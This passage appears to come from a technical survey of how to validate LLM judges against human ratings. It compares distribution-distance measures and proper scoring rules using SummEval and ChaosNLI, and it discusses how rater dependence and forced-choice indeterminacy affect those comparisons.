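People found 23.3% of the items easy that judges found hard. If the two kinds of hardness were unrelated, the figure would be about 25%. A simple classifier that used the texts' wording, length, and features such as digits and negations could identify these items slightly better than chance. Given one such item and one other, it would rank them correctly about 63% of the time. Cong and colleagues suggest sending items like these to people, but this classifier would misdirect many of them.

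The word "hard" is also somewhat misleading. The model gives each summary a single overall quality, but a summary can be good in one respect and bad in another. The experts rated the summary that repeats "camera" high for consistency and low for fluency. An estimate in between would fit neither set of ratings, so both items could appear hard even if all the raters agreed on them.

Cong and colleagues compared hardness with disagreement within each group. Among the people, hardness was strongly correlated with lower agreement (−0.83 to −0.87, on a measure of agreement that accounts for the size of disagreements). Among the judges, the correlations were much weaker (−0.37 to −0.62). Some items may count as hard for judges because the model describes them badly, rather than because the judges were unsure or divided.

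### How much depends on the crowd workers

Five of the eight human raters in the main analysis were crowd workers, whose scores are almost unrelated to the experts'. Cong and colleagues repeated the analysis with the seven judges that have at least 7 billion parameters, and then with the experts alone:

| Human raters | Judges | Correlation of summary quality | Correlation of hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
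| All eight | All 17 | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| All eight | Seven largest | 0.408 | 0.039 |
| Three experts | Seven largest | 0.688 | 0.092 |

Removing the ten smallest judges hardly changed the first correlation, but removing the crowd workers raised it from 0.408 to 0.688. A rough calculation shows why. If the expert and crowd averages vary equally and are unrelated, the average of three experts and five crowd workers has a correlation of $3/\sqrt{3^2+5^2}$, or about 0.51, with the expert average. Judges that match only the experts would then have a correlation of about 0.688 × 0.51 = 0.35 with the combined average, not far from the 0.408 that Cong and colleagues found. The "moderate" agreement in their main result therefore reflects the crowd ratings more than the judges.

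The Rasch model can't be used to detect copied ratings, because it treats ratings as independent once it has accounted for the summary, the rater and the rated quality. When the five crowd ratings are copies of one answer, they therefore count as five independent ratings. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) puts the crowd workers' reliability at 0.48 to 0.49 on each of the four qualities, about what one would expect if the copied half of the records agreed perfectly and the other half not at all.

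The finding about hardness holds up better when only the expert ratings are used. The correlation between hardness for the experts and hardness for the judges stayed near zero, and the share of hard consistency items was still 26.2 percentage points higher for the judges. But three ratings measure an item's hardness only noisily, which would keep the correlation low even if the same summaries were hard for both.

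### Ratings by the same person are not independent

Individual raters also matter when researchers use human ratings to decide which summarisation system is better. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 58 papers that used human raters to evaluate new systems. Most of the papers that checked for statistical significance used standard tests that treat every rating as independent. But if a rater likes one system's style, that preference affects every rating they give it, so a hundred ratings from that person contain much less information than ratings from a hundred different people.

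Steen and Markert measured the effect by simulation. They had 60 people rate summaries from four systems, along with human-written ones, and estimated how much raters differ in generosity and in their preferences for particular systems. They then generated artificial ratings for systems of equal quality. A test at the 5% level should find a difference between such systems in 5% of trials. With 100 articles and the same three people rating everything, the standard tests found a difference in about 40% of trials.

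SummEval's expert ratings have the same design, so a standard test that treats them as independent could easily find a difference that comes from the tastes of three people. The alternative annotator test avoids part of this problem by testing the judge against each rater separately. But its t-test still treats items as independent, even though SummEval's 1,600 summaries describe only 100 articles. Outperforming these three experts also doesn't show how the judge would compare with others.

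One solution is a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the variation between raters and between articles along with the differences between systems. Steen and Markert's version lets raters favour particular systems as well as differ in severity, whereas the Rasch model above includes only severity. Another solution is to average the ratings within groups that share no raters or articles and treat each average as one observation. Steen points out in *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization* that this leaves only one observation when the same three people rate everything.

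Steen and Markert found that the best way to compare systems on a fixed budget is to include more articles and collect only one rating per summary. In their study, raters agreed little on coherence (alpha was 0.22), but when they split the ratings into two halves with different raters and articles, the systems' average scores correlated at 0.96. However, one rating per summary doesn't show whether people disagree about it, so this design can't be used to estimate the distribution of human ratings for each summary.

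### A judge can pass without showing where people split

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge in their test returns the mean of the human ratings, or the majority label when the answers are categories. On every item, such a judge is at least as close to the other raters as any single rater is, so its average advantage probability is 1. A judge that drew its scores at random from the distribution of human ratings would reproduce the raters' disagreement but do worse on this measure, because it would sometimes draw an unpopular score.

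Omar and colleagues' test also favours judges that agree with the majority, because replacing a dissenting rating with the majority score raises alpha. They simulated two groups of raters with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Researchers who know each rater's group can run the test within each group.

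For other cases, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version in which a judge also fails if it raises agreement too much. This would catch a judge that always sided with the majority on disputed items. But alpha is a single number for the whole dataset, so a judge could still pass if it added disagreement on clear items and reduced it on disputed ones.

Suppose three raters give one summary 5, 5 and 2 and another 4, 4 and 4. In the alternative annotator test, a judge that scores both summaries 4 beats every rater on the first and ties with every rater on the second, so it has a perfect record. But its scores don't show that the raters disagreed about the first summary and agreed about the second.

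## Measuring the distance between rating distributions

A judge has to return a probability for every score, instead of a single number, to show that raters split over one summary and agreed about another. Researchers then need to measure how far those probabilities are from the human ratings. Several measures are in common use, and the choice of measure can change which judge comes out closer.

The summary with coherence ratings of 5, 5 and 2 has a human distribution of (0, ⅓, 0, 0, ⅔) over scores 1 to 5. Suppose judge A gives the five scores probabilities of 0.02, 0.28, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60, and judge B gives them 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.95. Both judges give 5 the highest probability, so both match the majority label and have the same accuracy. But A's probability of 0.28 for a score of 2 is much closer to the human share of ⅓ than B's 0.01.

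### The measures

In the formulas below, $p_i$ is the share of raters who chose score $i$ and $q_i$ is the judge's probability for it.

Chen and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* on SummEval:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Scores that no rater chose add nothing to the sum. For judge A, the sum is ⅓ ln(0.333/0.28) + ⅔ ln(0.667/0.60), or about 0.13. For judge B it is about 0.93, almost entirely because B gave so little probability to a score of 2. KL depends on the order of the two distributions. Three raters leave at least two of the five scores unused, so putting the judge first makes KL infinite for any judge that gives every score some probability.

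The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, reached when the two distributions have no score in common. Some researchers report its square root, the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, and some use base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1. Lyu and colleagues use the distance with natural logarithms as their main measure.

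The *Brier score*, as a distance between distributions, is the sum of the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{Brier}(p, q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

The last two measures use cumulative shares. Let $F_k$ be the share of raters who gave a score of $k$ or lower, and $G_k$ the judge's probability for a score of $k$ or lower. The *ranked probability score* (RPS) is then

$$\mathrm{RPS}(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} (F_k - G_k)^2,$$

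and the *earth mover's distance*, also known as the Wasserstein distance, is

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |F_k - G_k|.$$

If the probabilities were piles of earth one metre apart, the earth mover's distance would be the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. In the example, the human cumulative shares are 0, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. Judge A's are 0.02, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, all close to the human shares. Judge B's are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, of which only the first is close.

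| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.128 | 0.933 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.044 | 0.123 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.209 | 0.350 |
| Brier score | 0.013 | 0.185 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.006 | 0.271 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.137 | 0.910 |

Lower is better in every row, so judge A does better on every measure. The rows have different scales, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

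### Probabilities close to zero

KL has no upper limit. If judge B had given the 2 a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, its KL would have been about 0.77 higher. Each further division by ten would add the same amount, and at a probability of zero, KL is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise only from 0.123 to 0.143 even if B moved the 2's entire 0.01 to the 5.

A few items can therefore dominate a judge's average KL. The average can also depend on what number researchers fill in when a score's probability is missing. Chen and colleagues read only the five most likely tokens (the units of text a language model produces), the most that OpenAI's interface returned. They note that the probability of any token beyond the fifth is generally negligible, often below one in a million. But if one of the five tokens is not a score, some score has no recorded probability, and researchers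 have to fill in a small number. For a score that one rater in three chose, filling in $10^{-10}$ instead of $10^{-6}$ adds about 3.1 to KL, more than three times judge B's total.

Such a large KL penalty is fair if the 2 was a considered opinion, but not if it was a slip, which the judge could not be expected to predict.

### The order of the scores

KL, the Jensen–Shannon measures and the Brier score treat the scores as unordered categories. Suppose all three experts give a summary 5, and two judges each give the 5 a probability of 0.6. One judge puts the remaining 0.4 on 4, and the other puts it on 1. Both have a KL of 0.51, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.32, so these measures penalize a four-point miss no more than a one-point miss. The RPS and the earth mover's distance take the order into account. The RPS is 0.16 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second,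 and the earth mover's distances are 0.4 and 1.6.

This can change which judge scores better. For the ratings 5, 5 and 2, a judge C might give a probability of ⅔ to 5 and ⅓ to 3. C gives the right probability to a dissatisfied rater but places that rating one point too high. Yet judge B, which gives almost no probability to dissent, beats C on KL (0.93 against infinity), Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.12 against 0.23) and the Brier score (0.19 against 0.22). C beats B on RPS (0.11 against 0.27) and the earth mover's distance (0.33 against 0.91), which is the more sensible result for a quality scale.

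A measure that ignores order is appropriate when the answers have no order, as in SNLI and MNLI. Lyu and colleagues report RPS for rating scales and the Brier score for unordered answers. Like the mean, RPS treats all steps on the scale as the same size.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score and RPS come from weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain sees only whether it rains, not the true probability, so the score has to work with single outcomes. A *scoring rule* $S(q, y)$ assigns a penalty to the forecast $q$ when the outcome is $y$. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

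A rule is *proper* if forecasting the true distribution $t$ gives the lowest expected penalty:

$$\sum_y t_y\, S(t, y) \;\le\; \sum_y t_y\, S(q, y) \quad \text{for every forecast } q.$$

It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. Three strictly proper rules for ratings are

$$-\ln q_y, \qquad \sum_i \big(q_i - \mathbb{I}(y = i)\big)^2, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} \big(G_k - \mathbb{I}(y \le k)\big)^2.$$

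The first is the logarithmic score, and the others are the original forms of the Brier score and RPS.

Some plausible rules are not proper. One such rule rewards a judge with the probability it gave to the rating that a person then chose. Suppose two thirds of readers would give a summary a 5 and one third a 2. A judge that reports exactly this scores ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓, or 0.56, on average, while one that is certain of a 5 scores 0.67. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject this rule because it encourages overconfidence. They classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because the true distribution gets the best possible result, but so does any other forecast with the same most likely rating. Accuracy therefore can't separate judges A and B.

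To score a judge this way, researchers treat each rating as an outcome and average the penalties. Under RPS, judge A's penalty is 0.373 for each 5 and 1.273 for the 2, for an average of 0.673. Judge B's penalty is almost zero for each 5 but 2.804 for the 2, for an average of 0.937. Both averages exceed the values in the table by exactly ⅔. This difference is $\sum_k F_k(1-F_k)$, which measures the spread of the human ratings and is the same for every judge.

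The logarithmic score has the same relation to KL, and the original Brier score has it to the sum of squared differences. The judges will therefore rank in the same order whether researchers compute each judge's distance to the human distribution or its average penalty, as Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) point out in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*.

The two calculations still suggest different interpretations of the three ratings. A distance of 0 implies that the ideal judge would give exactly ⅓ to a rating of 2, although a larger group might have chosen it 20% or 45% of the time. An average penalty treats the three ratings as draws from an unknown distribution, so their shares need not match it exactly. A judge that knows the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty whether there are three raters or a hundred.

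Waghmare and Ziegel also give a theorem that extends this to a whole dataset. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by giving the right distribution for practically every item. So in principle, one rating per summary is enough to compare judges if there are many summaries. Lyu and colleagues caution that scoring individual ratings doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few of them.

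RPS has another advantage when some evaluators return only one number, because for a judge that is certain of one score, RPS equals the distance in points between that score and the rating. On the ratings 5, 5 and 2, a judge that always answers 5 has an average penalty of 1.00, while one that always answers 4, the mean, has 1.33. Both do worse than A and B. In the alternative annotator test, the judge that answers 4 beat all three raters on the same ratings.

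### Measures that reward overconfidence

The earth mover's distance and the Jensen–Shannon distance don't come from proper scoring rules, which is a problem when there are few raters. Suppose 80% of all readers would give a summary a 5 and 20% would give it a 2. If three readers chosen at random rate it, all three give it a 5 about half the time. The table compares two judges, with results averaged over every set of ratings the three readers might give.

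| Measure | Judge with the true probabilities | Judge certain of a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.160 | 0.280 |

By the first two measures, a judge that leaves out the dissenting fifth of readers scores better than one that gives exactly the right probabilities. Taking the square root makes the problem worse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for the true probabilities than for certainty (0.057 against 0.087), but it is slightly lower still, at 0.055, for a judge that gives the 2 only 15%.

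Thorarinsdottir and colleagues studied the same problem in climate science, where researchers compare a model's simulated temperatures with a limited number of observations. They showed that distances derived from proper scoring rules, including KL, the Brier score and the continuous version of RPS, favour the true distribution on average for any number of observations. The earth mover's distance is guaranteed to do so only as the number of observations grows very large. When the truth was spread evenly between 0 and 1, it favoured forecasts concentrated on a few points over the true distribution in simulations with up to 25 observations, many more than the three expert ratings SummEval has for each summary.

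Training on the earth mover's distance can go wrong for a related reason. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) describes neural networks that predicted a probability distribution over the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011. The network trained to minimise the earth mover's distance to individual observations did significantly worse than the others. The one trained on squared cumulative differences, as in RPS, had the lowest typical error, measured in years, and even the lowest earth mover's distance on new songs.

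Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, judge B has better logarithmic and Brier scores than judge C, but C has the better RPS. Results for real judges can also depend on the measure. Lyu and colleagues compared their method for adjusting a judge with an established one on 14 benchmarks. Theirs did better on 13 by Jensen–Shannon distance but worse on eight by KL, measured in one of their runs.

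### Comparing item by item or all at once

The calculations so far compare the judge with the raters on one item, and researchers can average the results over a dataset. They can also combine the ratings of all items into one *pooled* distribution and compare it with the average of the judge's probabilities. Pooling produces a smooth human distribution from thousands of ratings, but it no longer shows which text each rating was for.

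Suppose three raters all give one summary a 5 and another a 1, while a judge gives the first a 1 and the second a 5 with complete certainty. Half of the human ratings are 5s and half are 1s, and the same is true of the judge's ratings. Every pooled distance is therefore 0, even though the judge is wrong by four points on both summaries.

A judge could also match the pooled distribution without reading anything. About 85% of the expert ratings for consistency in SummEval are 5, so the judge could give a rating of 5 a probability of 85% for every summary, including those with invented facts, and set the other probabilities the same way. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar forecast, which predicts the temperature in Seattle on the Fourth of July from the historical record for that date. Its probabilities are right in the long run, but it can't distinguish a year with a heatwave from one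 without. Pooling still suits questions about the whole collection, such as what share of a system's ratings would be 2 or lower.

This uninformed judge is a useful baseline for item-by-item scores. If the individual consistency ratings had the same shares as the majority labels, the judge's average RPS would be about 0.30. For a quality where all five scores were equally common, it would be 0.80. An RPS of 0.35 would therefore be worse than the baseline in the first case and much better than the baseline in the second. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasts are for the same cases.

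### The binned divergence

Elangovan and colleagues propose a compromise between the two levels. They consider three ratings too few to form a distribution for each item, so they group the items by median human rating and pool the ratings within each group, or bin. Let $B_r$ be the set of items with a median of $r$, $n$ the number of items, and $P_r^h$ and $P_r^m$ the distributions of all human and all machine ratings in that bin. The *binned Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

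$$\mathrm{JS}_b = \sum_r \frac{|B_r|}{n}\, \mathrm{JS}\big(P_r^h, P_r^m\big).$$

For unordered answers, they group by the most frequent answer instead. The paper's formula uses base-2 logarithms and no square root, but its code uses natural logarithms and takes the square root. On the paper's three-item worked example, the code gives 0.39 and the formula gives 0.25, so the published values are really binned Jensen–Shannon distances.

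Binning would catch the judge that swapped the 5 and the 1, since those summaries have different medians, but it can't catch a swap between summaries in the same bin. Suppose people rate one summary 5, 5 and 5 and another 5, 5 and 2. A judge gives a rating of 2 a probability of one third for the first summary and zero for the second, with the remaining probability on 5. Both summaries have a median of 5, so they share a bin, where 2s make up one sixth of both the human ratings and the judge's predictions. The binned divergence is therefore 0, even though the judge predicts disagreement about the wrong summary.

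The same limitation affects the invented three-item example that Elangovan and colleagues use to support their measure. In it, one judge always picks a score that some rater chose, and the other never does. The binned measure correctly gives the first judge the better value, 0.56 against 0.65. But the first two items share a bin, and each judge gave a 1 to one of them and a 3 to the other, so the judges look identical in that bin and the whole difference comes from the third item.

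Grouping summaries by their observed median also distorts the human distribution that a judge is compared with. Suppose that 80% of readers would rate each summary 5 and 20% would rate it 2, and that three randomly chosen readers rate each of many such summaries. Among summaries with a median of 5, only 14% of the human ratings are 2s, because any summary with two or more 2s is in the other group. Among summaries with a median of 2, 69% of the ratings are 2s. A judge that correctly gives the 2 a probability of 20% every time appears wrong in both groups, and adding more summaries doesn't help.

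On SummEval's coherence ratings, Elangovan and colleagues report binned values of 0.36 for Mistral, 0.39 for G-Eval and 0.51 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Where all the experts agreed, the values rise to about 0.70 for all three judges, and where the experts all differed, they are between 0.30 and 0.50. The judges' Spearman correlations are also higher on the items where the experts agreed, so the higher values don't necessarily mean that the judges rank those items badly. When the experts agree, the human distribution in each bin is a single score, so a machine rating that is off by even one point counts as a complete mismatch.

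Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that binning can hide serious errors on individual items, such as a machine rating of 4 where every person gave a 1. They recommend reporting the binned value alongside correlations for groups of items with different levels of human agreement, and comparing distributions item by item when there are enough ratings.

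## How far the human ratings can be trusted as a distribution

The measures in the previous section treat the share of raters who chose each score as the correct answer. In SummEval those shares come from three people, who each had to pick one whole number and may sometimes have misread the text. More raters would make the shares more precise, but each would still have to pick one number and would still make mistakes.

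### Three raters and an even split

Suppose half of all readers would give a summary a 4 for coherence and the other half would give it a 2. Three readers chosen at random would all give it the same score a quarter of the time, and their ratings would then show no sign of the disagreement. The rest of the time, they would split two to one.

A judge that gives each of the two scores a probability of 50% has the distribution exactly right. Its KL divergence is 0.693 when the three readers agree and 0.057 when they split, so on average it is

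$$\tfrac14 \times 0.693 + \tfrac34 \times 0.057 \approx 0.22.$$

The table shows how this falls with more raters. It also includes a second judge, which wrongly gives the 4 a probability of 70% and the 2 a probability of 30%.

| Raters | Chance that all agree | Average KL, correct judge | Average KL, 70–30 judge | How often the 70–30 judge has the lower KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.216 | 0.303 | 50% |
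| 5 | 6% | 0.116 | 0.203 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.053 | 0.140 | 17% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.005 | 0.092 | 2% |

On average, the 70–30 judge is worse by the same 0.087 in every row, so a test with three raters per summary can rank the two judges correctly if it averages over enough summaries. A single summary can't reliably show which judge is better, because the worse judge has the lower KL whenever two or more of the three raters give a 4.

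The lowest expected KL for any judge also depends on how divided the readers are. With three raters, it is 0.22 if readers split evenly between two scores, 0.15 if 90% would give one score and 10% another, and 0 if all agree. An average KL of 0.15 could therefore be close to perfect on a disputed quality such as coherence but poor on consistency, where the experts gave mostly 5s.

### What a hundred raters changed

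To find out how much five ratings miss, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new ratings for each of 4,645 items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, uses sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, and items from αNLI, where people choose the likelier of two explanations for what happened between the beginning and end of a story.

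The pairs taken from SNLI and MNLI were only those on which the original five raters had split three to two. When 100 new raters labeled each pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the 1,514 SNLI pairs and 32% of the 1,599 MNLI pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters answered that the second sentence follows from the first, but 93 of the 100 new raters answered that it neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

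These percentages describe only pairs that were chosen because their labels were disputed. The changed labels make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets, which have about 10,000 pairs each. Those figures are minimums, because pairs that nobody rated again are counted as unchanged.

Chance could produce changes on this scale even if the original raters were careful. Suppose a share $p$ of all readers prefers the more popular of two answers. Five raters then split three to two for that answer with a probability proportional to $p^3(1-p)^2$, and three to two against it with a probability proportional to $p^2(1-p)^3$, so the majority label from such a split is wrong with probability $1-p$. If $p$ averaged 75%, a quarter of these labels would be wrong.

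The same formula holds when three raters split two to one. SummEval's experts did so on 67% of the coherence items, but the formula is only a rough guide for those items because the experts chose from five scores and could see one another's first-round ratings.

Agreement among five raters doesn't guarantee agreement among fifty. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five raters had all agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, well below the 0.80 for the disputed pairs but above the 0 that complete agreement would have given.

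They also had a separate group of 100 people rate 200 items from each of the three tasks. The KL between the two groups' distributions was about 0.04 on every task. The majority labels were less stable, matching on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and only 86% of the MNLI items. On some items the split is so even that no number of raters would settle the majority, and a few changed answers would flip the label while hardly affecting the distribution. For one SNLI pair, about whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", the new raters split exactly 50–50.

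With a reference this stable, researchers can also measure how much a small group of raters is worth. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measure error with squared differences, as in the Brier score. If $m$ people rate an item and $t_i$ is the true share for answer $i$, the expected error of their shares is

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(1 - \sum_i t_i^2\Big).$$

For an even split between two answers, this is 0.5 divided by the number of raters, which is about 0.17 with three raters and 0.005 with a hundred.

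Li, Yu and Li had 32 language models each choose one answer to every ChaosNLI item, and compared the share of models choosing each answer with the share of the hundred people who chose it. The models' error was as large as one would expect from 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Because the models tended to make the same errors, they estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0 people.

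On two of the three tasks, the models' combined answers were closer to the views of the hundred people than the ratings of three random people would be. Testing the models against three ratings per item on those tasks would therefore mean using a target less accurate than the models themselves.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Few researchers can pay for a hundred ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to balance the number of items against the number of raters per item when the total number of ratings is fixed. They used a simulation because they could not afford to collect enough new ratings.

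Pandita and colleagues fitted the simulation to five sets of human answers, on toxic social media comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive content, and two questions about tweets on jobs. In the simulation, model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, so it is as good as a model can be. Model B draws from a distorted version, which in the main results is 70% human distribution and 30% noise. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings with which a significance test could detect that A was better. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

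They compared the models on several measures, including KL, accuracy against the most common human answer, and *total variation*, which here is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the human ones. Each cell in the table gives the smallest successful budget, followed by the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation | KL divergence |
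|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 / 1 | 1,000 / 120 | 1,000 / 200 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 / 1 | 500 / 80 | 1,000 / 300 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 / 2 | 1,000 / 140 | 1,000 / 100 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 / 1 | 250 / 40 | 250 / 1 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 / 100 | 250 / 240 | 500 / 500 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. For total variation, the best number was always at least 40. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the study for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) say that reliable results often need more than 10 raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers choose the number of items and the number of raters per item to suit the measure.

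The very large numbers of raters per item in the table are a poor guide for testing a real judge. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers about eight comments, and 500 ratings with 500 raters covers a single tweet. The simulation can work with so few items because the same procedure makes model B worse on every item. A real judge may fail only on some kinds of text, such as fluent summaries with an invented fact, and a sample of eight summaries might not include any of that kind.

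The study may also exaggerate the need for raters because its simulated models give as many answers per item as the people do. Some of the benefit of a larger group therefore comes from measuring the models more precisely. That part would require no human ratings for a judge that reports its probabilities directly, a case Pandita and colleagues acknowledge their simulation doesn't cover.

Total variation also needs many raters for a reason that does not apply to proper scoring rules such as the ranked probability score. With one rater per item, a judge's total variation is twice the probability it gave to the scores the rater did not choose. Minimising it therefore means maximising the probability given to the rater's choice, which is the improper rule that Gneiting and Raftery reject.

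The best number of raters also depends on the criterion for success. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number for total variation was between 1 and 8.

Other studies also give different answers about how many ratings each item needs, depending on the purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets and found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues asked how often a repeated study would rank the systems in the same order. Rating every document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Steen and Markert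 also recommended rating more documents once each when comparing summarisers.

*Forest vs Tree* also assumes that ratings of different items are independent, although in practice the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real raters along with their habits. On the toxic comments, which groups of people had rated in batches of 20, the budget needed to compare models rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for the Jensen–Shannon distance. On the chatbot conversations, all of which the same 123 people had rated, the best number of raters for that distance rose from 40 to 100 with a budget of 1,000 ratings.

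SummEval is an extreme case of this dependence, since the same three experts rated every summary. With the same total of 19,200 scores, the researchers could have had ten experts rate 480 summaries, enough to cover all 16 systems on 30 articles. That would have shown much more clearly how raters disagree on each summary and reduced the influence of any one expert's habits, but it would have covered fewer than a third of the articles.

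### What a forced choice hides

Even with a hundred raters, the meaning of a 50–50 split can be unclear. The ChaosNLI instructions told people who felt uncertain to choose the best category. For the parachute pair, the raters may have been two groups, each sure of its answer, or all hundred may have found both answers defensible and picked one almost at random.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues separate these cases using each rater's *response set*, which contains every option the rater finds reasonable. "Follows" is in half of the raters' response sets if there are two camps over the parachute, but in all of them if everyone is torn. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the form has a separate option for every possible set. A yes-or-no form would need a "maybe" and an instruction to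 use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

An invented example shows why this matters even when the distribution of forced choices is known exactly. People and two judges assess whether a comment is toxic:

| | Choose "toxic" when forced | Of those who choose "not toxic", would also accept "toxic" | Find "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| Judge A | 40% | 0% | 40% |
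| Judge B | 25% | 44% | 58% |

The last column adds the two groups who accept "toxic". For people, the total is 40% plus 30% of the remaining 60%, or 58%. Suppose a website removes a comment if more than half of its readers could reasonably call it toxic. Judge B leads to the right decision and judge A to the wrong one. But judge A matches the forced choices exactly, so its KL is 0, while judge B's is about 0.05. Judge A would rank first on every distance in the previous section, and adding more raters would not change that.

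Guerdan and colleagues tested for this effect on 11 rating tasks. Four are the SummEval qualities, and the others are toxicity in online comments, the three kinds of question in ChaosNLI, the factual consistency of the QAGS summaries, and two qualities of chatbot replies. An earlier version of the paper, which used eight commercial models as judges, describes the toxicity task in the most detail. Under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues used response sets to decide which comments people would want removed, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

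The comparison has two important limitations. Guerdan and colleagues chose comments on which people disagreed a lot, with an agreement level between 0.2 and 0.5, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary comments. They also collected both forced choices and response sets from the judges, but only forced choices from the human raters. They reconstructed the human response sets by assuming a value for the 30% in the example above, so the "human decisions" in the toxicity case depend partly on that assumption.

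The study tried a range of values based on estimates from the judge models, which varied widely. For fluency in SummEval, the estimates ran from 0.10 to 0.53. If the human value was below about 0.2 to 0.3, choosing a judge by its KL on forced choices worked nearly as well as using response sets. Above that, forced choices became less reliable. The harm forced choice does in practice depends mainly on the human value, which the study did not measure.

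The results for SummEval itself are weaker evidence. A five-point scale allows 31 response sets, too many to estimate from a few ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced the scores to a yes for 4 or 5 and a no for anything lower. They list eight ratings per summary, which means they pooled the experts with the unreliable crowd workers.

The original scale still has this problem. Three experts who would all accept either a 3 or a 4 might give a summary 3, 4 and 4. A judge that assigns all its probability to 4 would then seem to miss a disagreement, even though all three experts would have accepted that score.

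Researchers don't need to collect every rating again to correct for this. In the experiments, about 100 pairs of answers, each a forced choice and a response set for the same item, were enough to estimate how the two relate. Judges selected with that estimate were almost as good as those selected with full knowledge of the response sets. But the paired answers came from the reconstructed human data, so the method still needs a test with real raters.

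### Error or real difference

Guerdan and colleagues also extend their model to include mistakes. If $\theta^*$ is the distribution of response sets that people would give after careful reading, the distribution of forced choices is

$$O = F E\, \theta^*.$$

Here $E$ describes how often mistakes turn one response set into another, and $F$ describes how people pick a single option from a set. With more ratings, we can estimate $O$ more precisely, but we still can't separate mistakes from considered opinions.

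The traditional way to deal with mistakes is to assume that each item has one true label and that every departure from it is an error. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating the labels and the raters' error rates together. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority. From these it estimates how often each rater gives each wrong answer, then uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. For an item with ratings $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the probability that the true label is $k$ is

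$$P(k \mid y_1, \dots, y_N) \propto P(k) \prod_{j=1}^{N} P_j(y_j \mid k),$$

where $P(k)$ is how common label $k$ is and $P_j(y_j \mid k)$ is how often rater $j$ gives the answer $y_j$ when the true label is $k$.

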